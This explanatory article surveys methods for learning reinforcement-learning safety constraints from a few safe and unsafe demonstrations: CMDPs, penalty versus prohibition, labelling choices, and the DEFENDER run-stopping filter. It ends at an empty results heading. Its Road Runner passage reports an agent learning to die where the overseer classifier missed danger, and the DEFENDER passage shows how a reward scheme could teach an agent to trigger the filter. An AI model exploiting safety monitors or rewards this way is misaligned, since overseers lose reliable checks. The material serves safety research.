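# Learning safety constraints for reinforcement learning from a few safe and unsafe demonstrations

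## Constraints, costs and what "task-agnostic" means

Reinforcement learning trains a computer agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the agent must respect while it does this. Engineers usually write these limits by hand, but a newer line of work tries to learn them from examples. People supply a few recorded runs, sometimes labelled safe or unsafe, and an algorithm works out what the agent should avoid.

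*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Nobody has to explain this to a human helper, so the robot's owner is likely to forget to specify it. Even an owner who remembers has to turn the rule into a function that returns a number for every situation the robot might be in and every movement it might make there. A limit on joint torque is easy to write, but a robot can drop a plate without exceeding any torque limit.

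Other domains have the same problem. A driver would understand the instruction "avoid terrain that will flip the vehicle", but it is very hard to design a function that captures it (*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, 2025). *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the safe gap between cars on a merging lane shrinks in slow, dense traffic and grows with speed and bad weather. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) observes that in tasks such as robotic surgery, people find it much easier to mark a whole recording as bad than to score the danger at each moment.

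### The constrained Markov decision process

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the arm and the plates are. An action is what the agent does next. A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. After every action, the agent receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities given by its dynamics. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$. A task is a reward function in a given environment, so making sandwiches and clearing the table are two tasks in the same kitchen. Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35.

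The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, which says how unsafe each action is in each state, and a budget $b$:

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b .$$

The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible on average while keeping its average total cost within a budget. A CMDP can have several cost functions, each with its own budget.

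The standard way to solve such a problem turns the budget into a price. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much reward one unit of cost is worth, and the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-b\big).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, the agent trains on the combined reward $r-\lambda c$ with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives this as a reason for the popularity of the expected-cost form, in which costs add up over time just as rewards do. In the version that Kim and colleagues use, $\lambda$ starts at zero. The algorithm trains a policy, measures its cost and raises $\lambda$ in proportion to any excess over the limit. If the cost is under the limit, it lowers $\lambda$, but never below zero. It then trains again, and at the end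 it returns an even mixture of all the policies it found.

The mixture lets the agent earn as much reward as possible within the cost budget. Suppose a robot has two routes. The careful route has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, the risky route has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the budget is an average cost of 0.5. The best permitted policy takes the risky route half of the time. No fixed penalty $\lambda$ per unit of cost produces that split by itself. The agent always takes the risky route when $\lambda$ is below 1, always takes the careful route when it is above 1, and is indifferent when it is exactly 1. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) makes the general point that a policy that always does the same thing in the same state may miss a bound that a randomised one can meet exactly.

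A budget above zero makes a constraint soft, meaning that the agent may enter a very costly state if the probability of getting there is small enough. For example, if the cost is the undiscounted number of broken plates, a budget of 0.1 allows a robot to break one plate in one run out of ten. A hard constraint sets the budget to the lowest possible cost, usually zero. Costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are zero with probability 1, so a zero budget rules out incurring any cost. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) states this requirement directly, as a condition that holds with probability 1 at every step.

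Wachi and colleagues list seven forms of constraint, including some in between these. One limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. That probability is awkward to optimise, but it never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, so some papers limit that number instead and accept the extra caution.

The last piece of machinery is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted:

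$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses this form; other authors multiply it by $1-\gamma$ so that the entries sum to one. In either form, expected cost is a weighted sum of the entries, and the budget sets a flat boundary in the space of possible occupancy measures, with the safe policies on one side. A blend of two safe policies' occupancy measures is therefore also on the safe side. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the same entries with different weights, so changing the task changes the reward weights but not the boundary.

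### Penalties and prohibitions

Someone who learns from demonstrations sees only behaviour. An expert who avoids a state may be obeying a rule, or may just find the state unpleasant enough to be worth a detour. Liu and colleagues use a small shortest-path problem to show that both explanations fit the same data but lead to different behaviour later.

Two routes lead to a goal. The shorter one passes through a state $s^c$ and earns 10, while the longer one avoids $s^c$ and earns 9. The expert always takes the longer route. A learner who knows these rewards can explain that choice by a prohibition on entering $s^c$ or by a penalty of $1+\eta$ for entering it, for any $\eta > 0$. If the task changes so that the longer route earns only $9-2\eta$ and the shorter one still earns 10, a learner who inferred the penalty will take the shorter route, which the prohibition would still forbid.

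| | Through $s^c$ | Around $s^c$ | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old task, reward alone | $10$ | $9$ | through |
| Old task, with penalty | $9-\eta$ | $9$ | around |
| Old task, with prohibition | not allowed | $9$ | around |
| New task, with penalty | $9-\eta$ | $9-2\eta$ | through |
| New task, with prohibition | not allowed | $9-2\eta$ | around |

The demonstrations put only a lower bound on the penalty. The expert gave up one unit of reward to stay out of $s^c$, so the penalty must be larger than one, but no demonstration shows whether the expert would give up two. A penalty of $1+\eta$ keeps the agent out as long as the detour requires giving up less than $1+\eta$ in reward. In the new task the detour requires giving up $1+2\eta$, so the agent enters $s^c$.

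In principle, a large enough penalty effectively prohibits unsafe actions. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) study people who have different goals but share a dislike of unsafe actions, and who say which of two trajectories they prefer. They prove that, for trajectories of $L$ steps, if each unsafe step carries a penalty greater than $2L$ times the largest per-step task reward, then everyone ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. But the penalty required depends on the size of the task rewards, which change with a new task.

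Lin and Brown also found that adding a learned preference reward to a new task's reward works badly in practice. The result is very sensitive to how the two are weighted, and the learned reward still favors the goals of earlier tasks. In one test, users who wanted a target speed of 0 supplied ten times as much data as users who wanted a speed of 5. The learned reward scored safe trajectories above unsafe ones, but it also overvalued the slow trajectories that the majority preferred. An agent trained with this reward on a task that requires speed is rewarded for moving slowly.

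Lindner and colleagues prove that, with soft constraints, two experts can obey the same constraint in two tasks even though no single penalty, added to both rewards, makes both experts optimal. Suppose the two-route robot's risky route earns 2 in one task and 4 in another, with a budget of 0.5 in both. The best permitted policy in each task splits evenly between the routes. An even split is optimal under a penalty only if the penalty leaves the routes tied, which takes a penalty of 1 in the first task and 3 in the second. Kim and colleagues reply that the result does not apply to their method, because they keep one cost function and rescale it for each task.

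Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalized the shortest-path argument as theorems and tested it in four small gridworlds. They show that, under a hard constraint, a learned cost function keeps the agent out of every state and action forbidden in both the old and new environments, while a change in rewards or dynamics can cancel a learned penalty. The new versions of the gridworlds raised the chance of a random move from 5 to 10 per cent and the goal reward from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15 respectively. Agents with learned penalties entered forbidden squares, while those with learned cost functions reduced their cost to zero and approached the expert's reward.

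The upper bound from Yue and colleagues on the number of samples needed is larger for the cost function than for the penalty by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The guarantee covers only the overlap between the old and new forbidden regions. It does not hold under a soft constraint, although Yue and colleagues still find the cost function more robust than the penalty when rewards change. Grids with forbidden squares are about the most favorable test case.

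Mistaken prohibitions also transfer to new tasks. If the expert avoided $s^c$ out of habit, or for a reason missing from the reward function, the agent will avoid a harmless state no matter how much reward it loses. With a penalty instead, the agent would enter the state once avoiding it lost more reward than the penalty.

### Two senses of "task-agnostic"

Researchers use "task-agnostic" for two largely unrelated properties. In the weaker sense, a method is task-agnostic if it can be applied to any task without task-specific input, such as a hand-written constraint. *DEFENDER* (Correia and Alexandre, 2023) uses the word this way for a filter that ends a training run once the run resembles unsafe demonstrations more than safe ones. The user may still need trial and error to find a filter that suits the task, and the penalty for a stopped run comes from the task's reward function.

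In the stronger sense, "task-agnostic" means that the learned constraint is transferable, so a constraint learned on some tasks also separates safe from unsafe behaviour on others. Only an experiment with at least two tasks can support a claim of transfer, and such experiments are rarer than the terminology suggests. Yue and colleagues say that work on learning constraints from experts has mostly tested the constraint in the environment where the algorithm learned it.

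There are exceptions. Lindner and colleagues infer driving constraints from trajectories with different, unknown rewards, such as for turning left or turning right, and then optimise a new reward, such as for going straight. This is a change of task in the strict sense, because the goal changes while the roads and rules stay the same. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) reports a change of surroundings. A robot that had learned to carry a tray safely kept doing so around a T-shaped object that was absent from its training.

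*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes reusing features learned in one simulated task, PointButton1, to inform an agent about safety in another, PointGoal1. Even frozen, the features let the agent learn the new task from less data and meet its constraint sooner than an agent that started from scratch. This cross-task result is real but modest, because the agent kept training with a constrained algorithm that works from a cost signal, so the features did not have to define what was unsafe.

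One recent result suggests that safe behavior learned on some tasks may not transfer to new ones. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to copy either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, then measured how closely the agents matched their teachers on unseen tasks. They ran the experiment on a simple linear control problem, a simulated quadcopter and a language model that handles customer records. The two teachers were about equally easy to copy on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to copy on new tasks. Their theory for the linear case suggests this is because the best controller can change much more sharply with the task when it must also withstand disturbances, which makes it harder to learn from samples.

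These agents copied actions and knew any forbidden states in advance, so the result bears more on imitation than on learned constraints. If anything, it favours learning the rule separately from the behaviour, because a rule like "do not break plates" applies to every chore, while the safe way to move one's arms varies from chore to chore.

### Three data settings

Methods differ most in the data the learner starts with. The most direct approach is to give it labelled safe and unsafe demonstrations, so that it can compare new behaviour with each group. The sets can be small. Correia and Alexandre used between 10 and 50 demonstrations of each kind. But someone has to obtain the unsafe demonstrations, which on a physical robot may mean breaking objects such as plates.

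Often a few unsafe examples already exist, but the rest of the data has no reliable labels. A car company, for example, may have a few recordings of drivers running red lights and a large amount of unsorted ordinary driving. Burnwal and colleagues study this setting, in which the learner has a few unsafe trajectories and a large unlabelled set that mixes safe and unsafe ones. They call the unsafe trajectories "non-preferred", meaning that they earn a high reward but violate the constraint. The learner sees no rewards or costs and cannot interact with the environment. It relies mainly on a difference in average cost, which should be lower for the unlabelled set than for the unsafe set because the unlabelled set contains some safe trajectories.

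In the remaining setting, inverse constraint learning, every demonstration is safe and the learner must infer what is unsafe from what the experts chose not to do. Kim and colleagues look for behaviour that would have earned more reward than the expert's and conclude that it was probably forbidden. This requires a known reward and an expert who was trying to maximise it. Lindner and colleagues don't need the reward. They allow only policies whose occupancy, or a summary of it, is a weighted average of the demonstrated ones. This is safe but can leave the agent with few policies to choose from on a new task.

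Some methods that learn from safe experts also use a second dataset. Zhang and colleagues note that ICSDICE, the main earlier method for learning constraints from fixed recordings, needs additional trajectories from policies that may have violated the constraint. Their own method fits a dynamics model to the safe demonstrations and uses it to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward. It treats these as stand-ins for unsafe data, and no robot has to carry them out.

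## Collecting and labelling the demonstrations

Before training, the people collecting the data decide how much of a run each label covers, what counts as unsafe, and where the unsafe runs will come from. Poor choices are hard to fix later because no algorithm can recover a distinction missing from the data.

### How much of a run each label covers

Suppose a robot's run lasts 1,000 steps. A person can label the whole run, cut it into segments and label each one, or label every state. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, use the same rule for any length: a segment is unsafe if the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in it. If $p(s_t,a_t)$ is the probability that one step is safe, the probability that the segment from step $i$ to step $j$ is safe is

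$$p(\tau_{i:j})=\prod_{t=i}^{j}p(s_t,a_t).$$

If a run is labelled unsafe whenever any of its steps is unsafe, a safe label on a 1,000-step run means that every step was safe, while an unsafe label means only that at least one was not. Dividing the run into 20 segments and labelling each one locates an unsafe step to within 50 steps, but takes 20 judgements instead of one. Labelling the state at every step shows exactly which ones are unsafe, but takes 1,000 judgements.

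In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), watching an agent play the video game Pong and blocking its dangerous moves took about 0.8 seconds per frame. At that speed, 1,000 frames take about 13 minutes. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), people judged whole trajectories, each covering five seconds of planned driving, taking about five seconds per trajectory.

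The best length of segment to label depends on the danger. Chirra and colleagues used one label per run for tasks such as staying under a speed limit. They labelled single states when a robot had to avoid small obstacles, because it brushed against them too briefly for a long segment to be informative. They also labelled single states in a driving simulator, because an untrained agent drove so badly that every long segment would have been unsafe, leaving the learner no safe examples for comparison. A script with access to the true costs supplied all of these labels, so the experiments do not show how well people would do the labelling.

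A labeller can also mark just the moment of failure, which takes less work than labelling every state. But the mistake that caused the failure may come much earlier. Saunders and colleagues note that when an agent loses a point in Pong, it may have made the critical error hundreds of frames earlier, so they studied only catastrophes that an overseer could prevent at the last moment.

### What counts as unsafe

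The simplest definition of an unsafe demonstration is a run that ended in a crash. In *FPV-CRASH*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected videos from drones' onboard cameras and counted a crash only where visible or highly credible contact ended controlled flight. Such labels need little judgement, but a dangerous run that avoids a crash by luck is labelled safe, as when a driver runs a red light at an empty junction.

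A definition based on cost counts running the red light as a violation, but papers combine cost with reward in different ways. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) classifies a run as bad if its cost exceeds the budget or its reward is too low. SafeMIL (Burnwal and colleagues) requires both a violation and a high reward. The table applies these definitions to four drives, with a cost of one for running a red light or colliding and a budget of zero.

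| Drive | Crash | Over budget | Over budget or low reward | Over budget and high reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time, no violation | safe | safe | good | safe |
| Early, runs a red light, hits nothing | safe | unsafe | bad | unsafe |
| Very late, no violation | safe | safe | bad | neither |
| Hits a barrier near the start | unsafe | unsafe | bad | neither |

A learner given only crash labels can find out which situations end in collisions, but it has no reason to avoid running red lights where drivers usually do so without crashing. A budget fixes this, but once it is above zero, a safe label no longer means that every step of the run was safe. One benchmark task that Chirra and colleagues use has a budget of 40, so a run with 39 unsafe steps would still be labelled safe.

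The definition from Hoang and colleagues suits their purpose of improving an agent on one task by imitating good runs and avoiding bad ones. It is a poor basis for a constraint that should carry over to other tasks. It labels a late drive unsafe along with the dangerous ones, so a learner may learn that driving slowly is unsafe, and what counts as late depends on the task.

Requiring a high reward avoids that confusion. If the unsafe drivers are as competent as the safe ones, a difference in skill cannot explain the difference in labels. But the definition leaves out the car that hits a barrier near the start, and a learner needs to know about barriers too. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), a later method for the same setting, goes further and defines unsafe demonstrations as high-reward runs that violate several constraints by a large margin. Such runs are easy for people to recognise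 but give little indication of where the limit lies.

The unlabelled runs then matter more, and methods make different assumptions about them. According to the OSIL paper, the earlier method SafeDICE assumes that each unlabelled run has either a low or a high cost, while preference-based methods work best if all the unlabelled runs are safe. Ordinary driving data would satisfy neither assumption, because many drives are slightly unsafe.

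### Two suspect cells

The choice of runs can matter more than their number. For example, a robot crosses a grid, and a run is unsafe if it enters any dangerous cell. Three unsafe runs all pass through cells X and Y, while the safe runs avoid both. Every other cell on the unsafe routes also appears in some safe run. At least one of X and Y must therefore be dangerous, but whether it is X, Y or both cannot be determined from the labels.

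| Explanation | Original runs | Add an unsafe run through X and Y | Add an unsafe run through Y only | Add a safe run through Y only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only X is dangerous | possible | possible | ruled out | possible |
| Only Y is dangerous | possible | possible | possible | ruled out |
| Both are dangerous | possible | possible | possible | ruled out |

If every unsafe run passes through both X and Y, the danger could be in X, in Y or in both, and fifty more such runs would not narrow this down. One safe run through Y would show that Y is safe, so X must be dangerous. An unsafe run through Y alone would be less useful, because it would show that Y is dangerous but not whether X is.

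This reasoning depends on the definition of "unsafe". Suppose X and Y each have a cost of one and the budget is one. The original runs are unsafe because their total cost is two, while the new run stays within the budget and is safe, even though Y has the same cost as X. The reasoning also depends on the learning algorithm. The classifier that Chirra and colleagues use marks a state as unsafe if fewer than half of its appearances come from safe segments. After the new run, Y has one safe appearance out of four, so it stays marked as unsafe until two more safe runs pass through it.

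The new run is valuable because it has Y, like the unsafe runs, but not X. Two runs that differ in only one respect isolate the cause, which many similar runs cannot do. Sun and colleagues apply this idea to labelling. They show a planned trajectory beside an expert's trajectory in the same scene and ask whether the planned one adds a threat, rather than whether it is safe. The traffic and the road are the same in both, so only the driving differs. They compared these answers with an existing 10-point human rating of the same kind of driving and found added threats in 40 per cent of the trajectories with the highest ratings. However, if the expert drives dangerously, the comparison misses the danger in an equally dangerous trajectory because it adds no threat.

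Unsafe demonstrations that resemble one another also leave other dangers out of the data. *DexDICE* (2026) reports that SafeDICE exceeded the cost limit on 20 of 38 tasks. The paper attributes this to unsafe demonstrations that covered too little of the possible unsafe behaviour, leaving gaps the agent could exploit.

### Where unsafe runs come from

Someone has to send the robot through a situation before knowing whether it is dangerous, but in a simulator this harms nobody. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes 5,000 simulated runs of a robot arm working at a cluttered table, 88.6 per cent of which contain at least one violation. The team made them because it knew of no existing dataset of such runs with enough information to label single frames reliably. *MANIGUARD* (2026) uses programs that monitor the simulation and attach safety labels automatically,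 although the 8,000 runs in its released collection are all safe and successful.

Simulated labels take almost no effort per run, but somebody has to write the monitor that produces them, so the cost function is still written by hand. They therefore help most when the learner must later recognise danger without the simulator's perfect information, for example from a camera image.

Researchers can cause real failures if the hardware is cheap enough. For *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) crashed a small drone 11,500 times in 20 indoor spaces by flying it in straight lines in random directions until it hit something. This took 40 hours of flying, and the drone's protective hull was cheap to replace. An accelerometer detected each impact. The team labelled the start of each flight as safe and the end as unsafe, and discarded the middle. Each flight supplied a safe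 and an unsafe view of the same room, differing mainly in the distance to the obstacle.

In a corridor with glass doors that was not part of its training, the resulting controller flew an average of 27.9 metres before colliding. A controller that estimated depth from the camera image flew 3.1 metres, and human pilots flew 84 metres. Few machines can be crashed this freely to collect data. *On-board Deep-learning-based Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Fault Cause Detection and Identification* (2020) moved some of its crash experiments to a simulator because its drones broke too easily when they fell.

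A person can also break the rules on purpose without causing an accident. In *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator* (2016), an instructor alternated between driving properly and driving on or beyond the edge of the road. The instructor knew which was which, so labelling took almost no extra work. This method works for violations such as leaving the lane, but not for ones such as hitting a pedestrian, and it covers only the violations that the instructor thinks of.

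Using accident records causes no new harm, but the way they are selected can introduce bias. Zhang and colleagues built the drone-crash collection from 526 crash clips, taken from about 40 YouTube compilations, and 526 normal clips, taken from just three, so a classifier could learn to recognise the compilation instead of the danger. They also trained a model to find the moment of impact, and its average error rose from 0.56 to 0.72 seconds when they tested it on compilations it had not seen. The collection also consists of videos, while most of the methods in this field require logs of states and actions.

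Human intervention produces examples of unsafe actions without letting those actions happen. An overseer watches the agent and blocks dangerous actions, and each decision to block or allow becomes a label. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) adds that interventions show how to recover from states close to failure, which ordinary demonstrations rarely reach. However, nobody finds out whether a blocked action would have caused harm.

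The main expense is the overseer's time, which Saunders and colleagues estimate as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the learner needs to see. In Pong the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Starting with an agent that cautious would have required about 110 days of watching to collect the same 120 examples. It is cheapest to collect unsafe examples from a bad agent.

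Simulation studies of intervention often avoid this expense by replacing the human. In its simulated experiments, *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) used another agent, trained for 20 million steps, in place of the human. Such experiments can compare algorithms, but they show little about what people would notice or how long they would stay alert.

### How little data is enough

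*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) tests how the amount and kind of initial data affect an agent that continues to learn by acting. The agent starts with demonstrations of two kinds, runs that reach a goal and runs made to violate the constraint. It uses them to learn a model of the dynamics, a classifier for constraint violations, and a "safe set" of states that resemble those on successful runs. It then plans a few steps ahead, staying close to the safe set and away from predicted violations.

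They varied the number of demonstrations in three simulated navigation tasks, using small images as input. In the simplest task, where the agent steers around a block, it reached the goal only with at least 125 demonstrations. In another, where it passes through a narrow gap, it failed with fewer than 50. In a version of the block task where the agent controls its acceleration instead of its velocity, it failed with every number they tried.

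An agent with too little data missed the goal, added its failed runs to the training data, and then judged even fewer states to be safe, which caused more failures. After 50 updates, the safe set was nearly empty and the agent stayed where it started. Optimistic forgetting addresses this by discarding the latest 25 runs if the agent's return over them falls below a threshold. With this method, the agent learned the simplest task from 25 demonstrations and the acceleration task from 125.

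These numbers measure how much data the agent needs to reach the goal, not how much it needs to recognise danger. The learning curves show return rather than collisions, and the discarded runs may include informative violations. The safe set consists of states that led to the goal, so it would not carry over to a task with a different goal.

A further experiment compared sources of demonstrations in the simplest task, this time giving the agent its exact position. Each dataset had 200 demonstrations, half reaching the goal and half hitting the block. In one, hand-designed controllers produced all the demonstrations. In another, they produced only the runs that hit the block, and a trained agent produced the runs that reached the goal. For the last, an agent practised four distinct behaviours for 4 million steps. Quessy and colleagues kept a behaviour that reached the goal, then started the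 agent from random positions to collect runs that hit the block.

The agent learned fastest from the hand-designed controllers, whose runs went straight to the goal and stopped there. The automatically generated runs tended to overshoot but were more varied, and after 50 further episodes the agent that started from them had a larger safe set. Quessy and colleagues conclude that good demonstrations help early on and that diverse ones help the agent explore safely later. The demonstrations were always split evenly between successes and violations, so the experiment does not show which balance is best.

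The automatic method still needed supervision. The practising agent was rewarded for approaching the goal, and it got stuck on the block until the researchers added a penalty for touching the block, so they had to specify the constraint to generate examples of violating it. The method also failed to produce useful data for the acceleration task in a reasonable time.

### Wrong labels and disagreement

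If someone wrongly marks the run through Y as safe, the learner treats a dangerous cell as safe, and the dataset is too small to contain another run that contradicts it. Random labelling errors do measurable damage even in larger datasets. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that corrupting 5 per cent of the labels in a simulated navigation task raised the distance between the learned and true cost distributions from 16.8 to 24.5. Driving tasks were less affected, apparently because lane lines and minimum distances define the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour more sharply.

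Agents can also seek out a classifier's errors. Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier to take over from the human overseer in the game Road Runner, where dying at the right moment lets the player repeat an easy level and score more points. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to die at a spot at the top of the screen where the classifier did not recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the classifier. The death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

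Automatic labelling also makes systematic errors, which more data of the same kind will not average out. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) examined, on a simulated pendulum, two methods that generate unsafe labels from safe expert runs. One tries out actions from each expert state and labels the resulting states as unsafe, although many lie beside states that the expert visited safely. The other labels as unsafe the states at the edge of the region that the expert visited, but it wrongly included some states near the origin.

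People often disagree about what is unsafe, and how often they disagree depends on the question they are asked. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When a second person checked 53 of the drone-crash clips, Zhang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.88 on whether a clip contained a recognisable impact. The two annotators placed the impact within half a second of each other in 85.7 per cent of clips. Both figures probably overstate how reliable the labels are, because the first annotator had already removed ambiguous clips.

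Sun and colleagues had people label threats, which is harder than labelling collisions because a threat need not lead to one. Three researchers labelled 151 driving scenes with a kappa of 0.71, and two people from outside the project were less consistent. Some disagreements were oversights, such as missing a small drift over a double yellow line. Others came from different readings of the scene, such as when a driver who keeps left looks fine to someone who thinks the road is one-way. Two of the researchers were also inconsistent at first, but improved after the instructions included more worked examples. The outsiders did not receive that training, so their results do not show that ordinary labellers are unsuitable.

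Dropping the cases on which people disagree can raise a model's measured accuracy, but it tends to remove examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where a learned constraint most needs them. When Sun and colleagues dropped such cases, one model's accuracy at predicting the labels rose to 100 per cent on a small test set, whereas models trained on the original labels had reached about 80 per cent.

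## Stopping a run that resembles the unsafe demonstrations

The most direct way to use labelled demonstrations is to compare the agent's run with them during the run. DEFENDER, the run-stopping filter from Correia and Alexandre, makes this comparison at every step of training, without learning a cost function. The safe demonstrations don't have to show the task done well, as long as they avoid unsafe states.

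### Aligning runs of different speeds

A robot can fall the same way quickly or slowly, and a step-by-step comparison can make the two falls look different. Dynamic time warping therefore aligns the runs first. It matches every state in one run to at least one state in the other, in order, with the two first states matched to each other and the two last states matched to each other. Of all such alignments, it finds the one with the smallest total distance between matched states.

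Let $c(i,j)$ be the distance between state $i$ of the agent's run and state $j$ of a demonstration, and let $D(i,j)$ be the lowest cost of aligning the first $i$ states of one with the first $j$ of the other. Then

$$D(i,j)=c(i,j)+\min\{D(i-1,j),\;D(i,j-1),\;D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

The calculation starts from $D(1,1)=c(1,1)$, ignores neighbours outside the table, and ends at the last cell, which holds the alignment cost.

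Suppose a walking robot has leaned forward by 1, 2 and then 4 degrees. In an unsafe demonstration, the lean was 1, 1, 2 and 5 degrees before the robot fell. With the difference in degrees as the distance, the table of $D$ is:

| Agent's run ↓ / unsafe demonstration → | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | **1** |

In the last cell, 4 and 5 differ by 1 and the smallest neighbouring value is 0, so the total distance is 1. The best path matches the agent's first reading to both of the demonstration's 1s, then 2 to 2 and 4 to 5. For a safe demonstration with leans of 1, 2, 2 and 1, the same calculation gives a distance of 3. The run is closer to the unsafe demonstration, so DEFENDER would stop it. Without warping, comparing only the first three readings gives a distance of 3 from the unsafe demonstration and 2 from the safe one, so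 DEFENDER would let the run continue.

A full table for two 1,000-step runs has a million cells. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes a common shortcut, which allows matches only between states whose positions in their runs differ by at most a fixed number of steps. Correia and Alexandre use FastDTW, an approximate version of DTW that needs less time and memory.

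### What happens at each step

When the agent proposes an action, DEFENDER adds the current state to its record of the run. It then computes one alignment cost for the safe group and one for the unsafe group. If the safe cost is lower, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, DEFENDER blocks the action and ends the run.

The agent also has to learn from the stop, or it will try the same thing again. The algorithms that Correia and Alexandre tested, SAC and TD3, learn from records containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A blocked action has no real reward or next state, so DEFENDER supplies both. It assigns the lowest reward that the task's reward function can give, and it predicts the next state with a small neural network trained on the agent's experience. Standard SAC and TD3 ignore the next state when an action ends the run, so the prediction may make little difference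 to what the agent learns.

The penalty's effect depends on how the task gives rewards. In the tasks that Correia and Alexandre used, the agent earns reward for staying upright, so being stopped also means losing everything it could have earned later. But suppose a robot receives −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. The lowest reward is then −1, so an agent that triggers the filter immediately loses one point, while one that takes a safe 50-step route loses 50, and the agent would learn to trigger the filter.

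In the version that records only states, the decision to block does not depend on the proposed action, so in a given situation either every action is blocked or none is. The agent can avoid the penalty only by learning to stay out of situations where every action is blocked. A version that records both states and actions takes the proposed action into account.

### Choosing among 576 strategies

Correia and Alexandre considered eight rules for choosing which parts of the agent's run and a demonstration DEFENDER compares. One uses the complete demonstration, and another uses only as many of its last steps as the agent has taken. The other six use a window of 5 or 10 steps on the agent's run, on the demonstration, or on both. Each rule produces one cost per demonstration, and DEFENDER then takes the minimum, maximum or mean over the safe or unsafe group, which makes 24 ways to measure closeness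 to a group. The two groups can use different ones, which gives $24^2=576$ strategies.

In the results, for example, "MeanDemoW5" applies a 5-step window to each demonstration and averages the costs. "MinDemoW10" applies a 10-step window and keeps the cost for the closest demonstration.

Windows matter because alignment adds up the distances between matched states. A safe demonstration can last 1,000 steps, while an unsafe one ends when the robot crashes, so a short run matched against complete demonstrations could look closer to the unsafe ones just because they have fewer states to match. All five state-only strategies that Correia and Alexandre selected use fixed windows.

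To select the stopping strategies, they trained an unfiltered SAC agent on three tasks, saved its runs and worked out where each strategy would have stopped them. A strategy's score was the average fraction of a run it allowed, multiplied by the fraction of runs that ended safely. For example, a strategy that allowed 80 per cent of the average run and kept 90 per cent of runs safe would score 0.72. They averaged the scores over the three tasks and kept the top five strategies each for states alone and for states with actions.

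One of the winning filters stopped almost everything, even though this score should rule out such a filter. It takes the minimum cost over 5-step windows for the safe group and 10-step windows for the unsafe group, applied to the agent's states and actions. In live training it left the agent with rewards of 1, 8 and −4 on the three tasks, probably because many of the saved runs came from an agent that had already improved. In live training the agent starts out clumsy, and if the filter stops it every time, it never gets the practice it needs.

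### Results on three simulated robots

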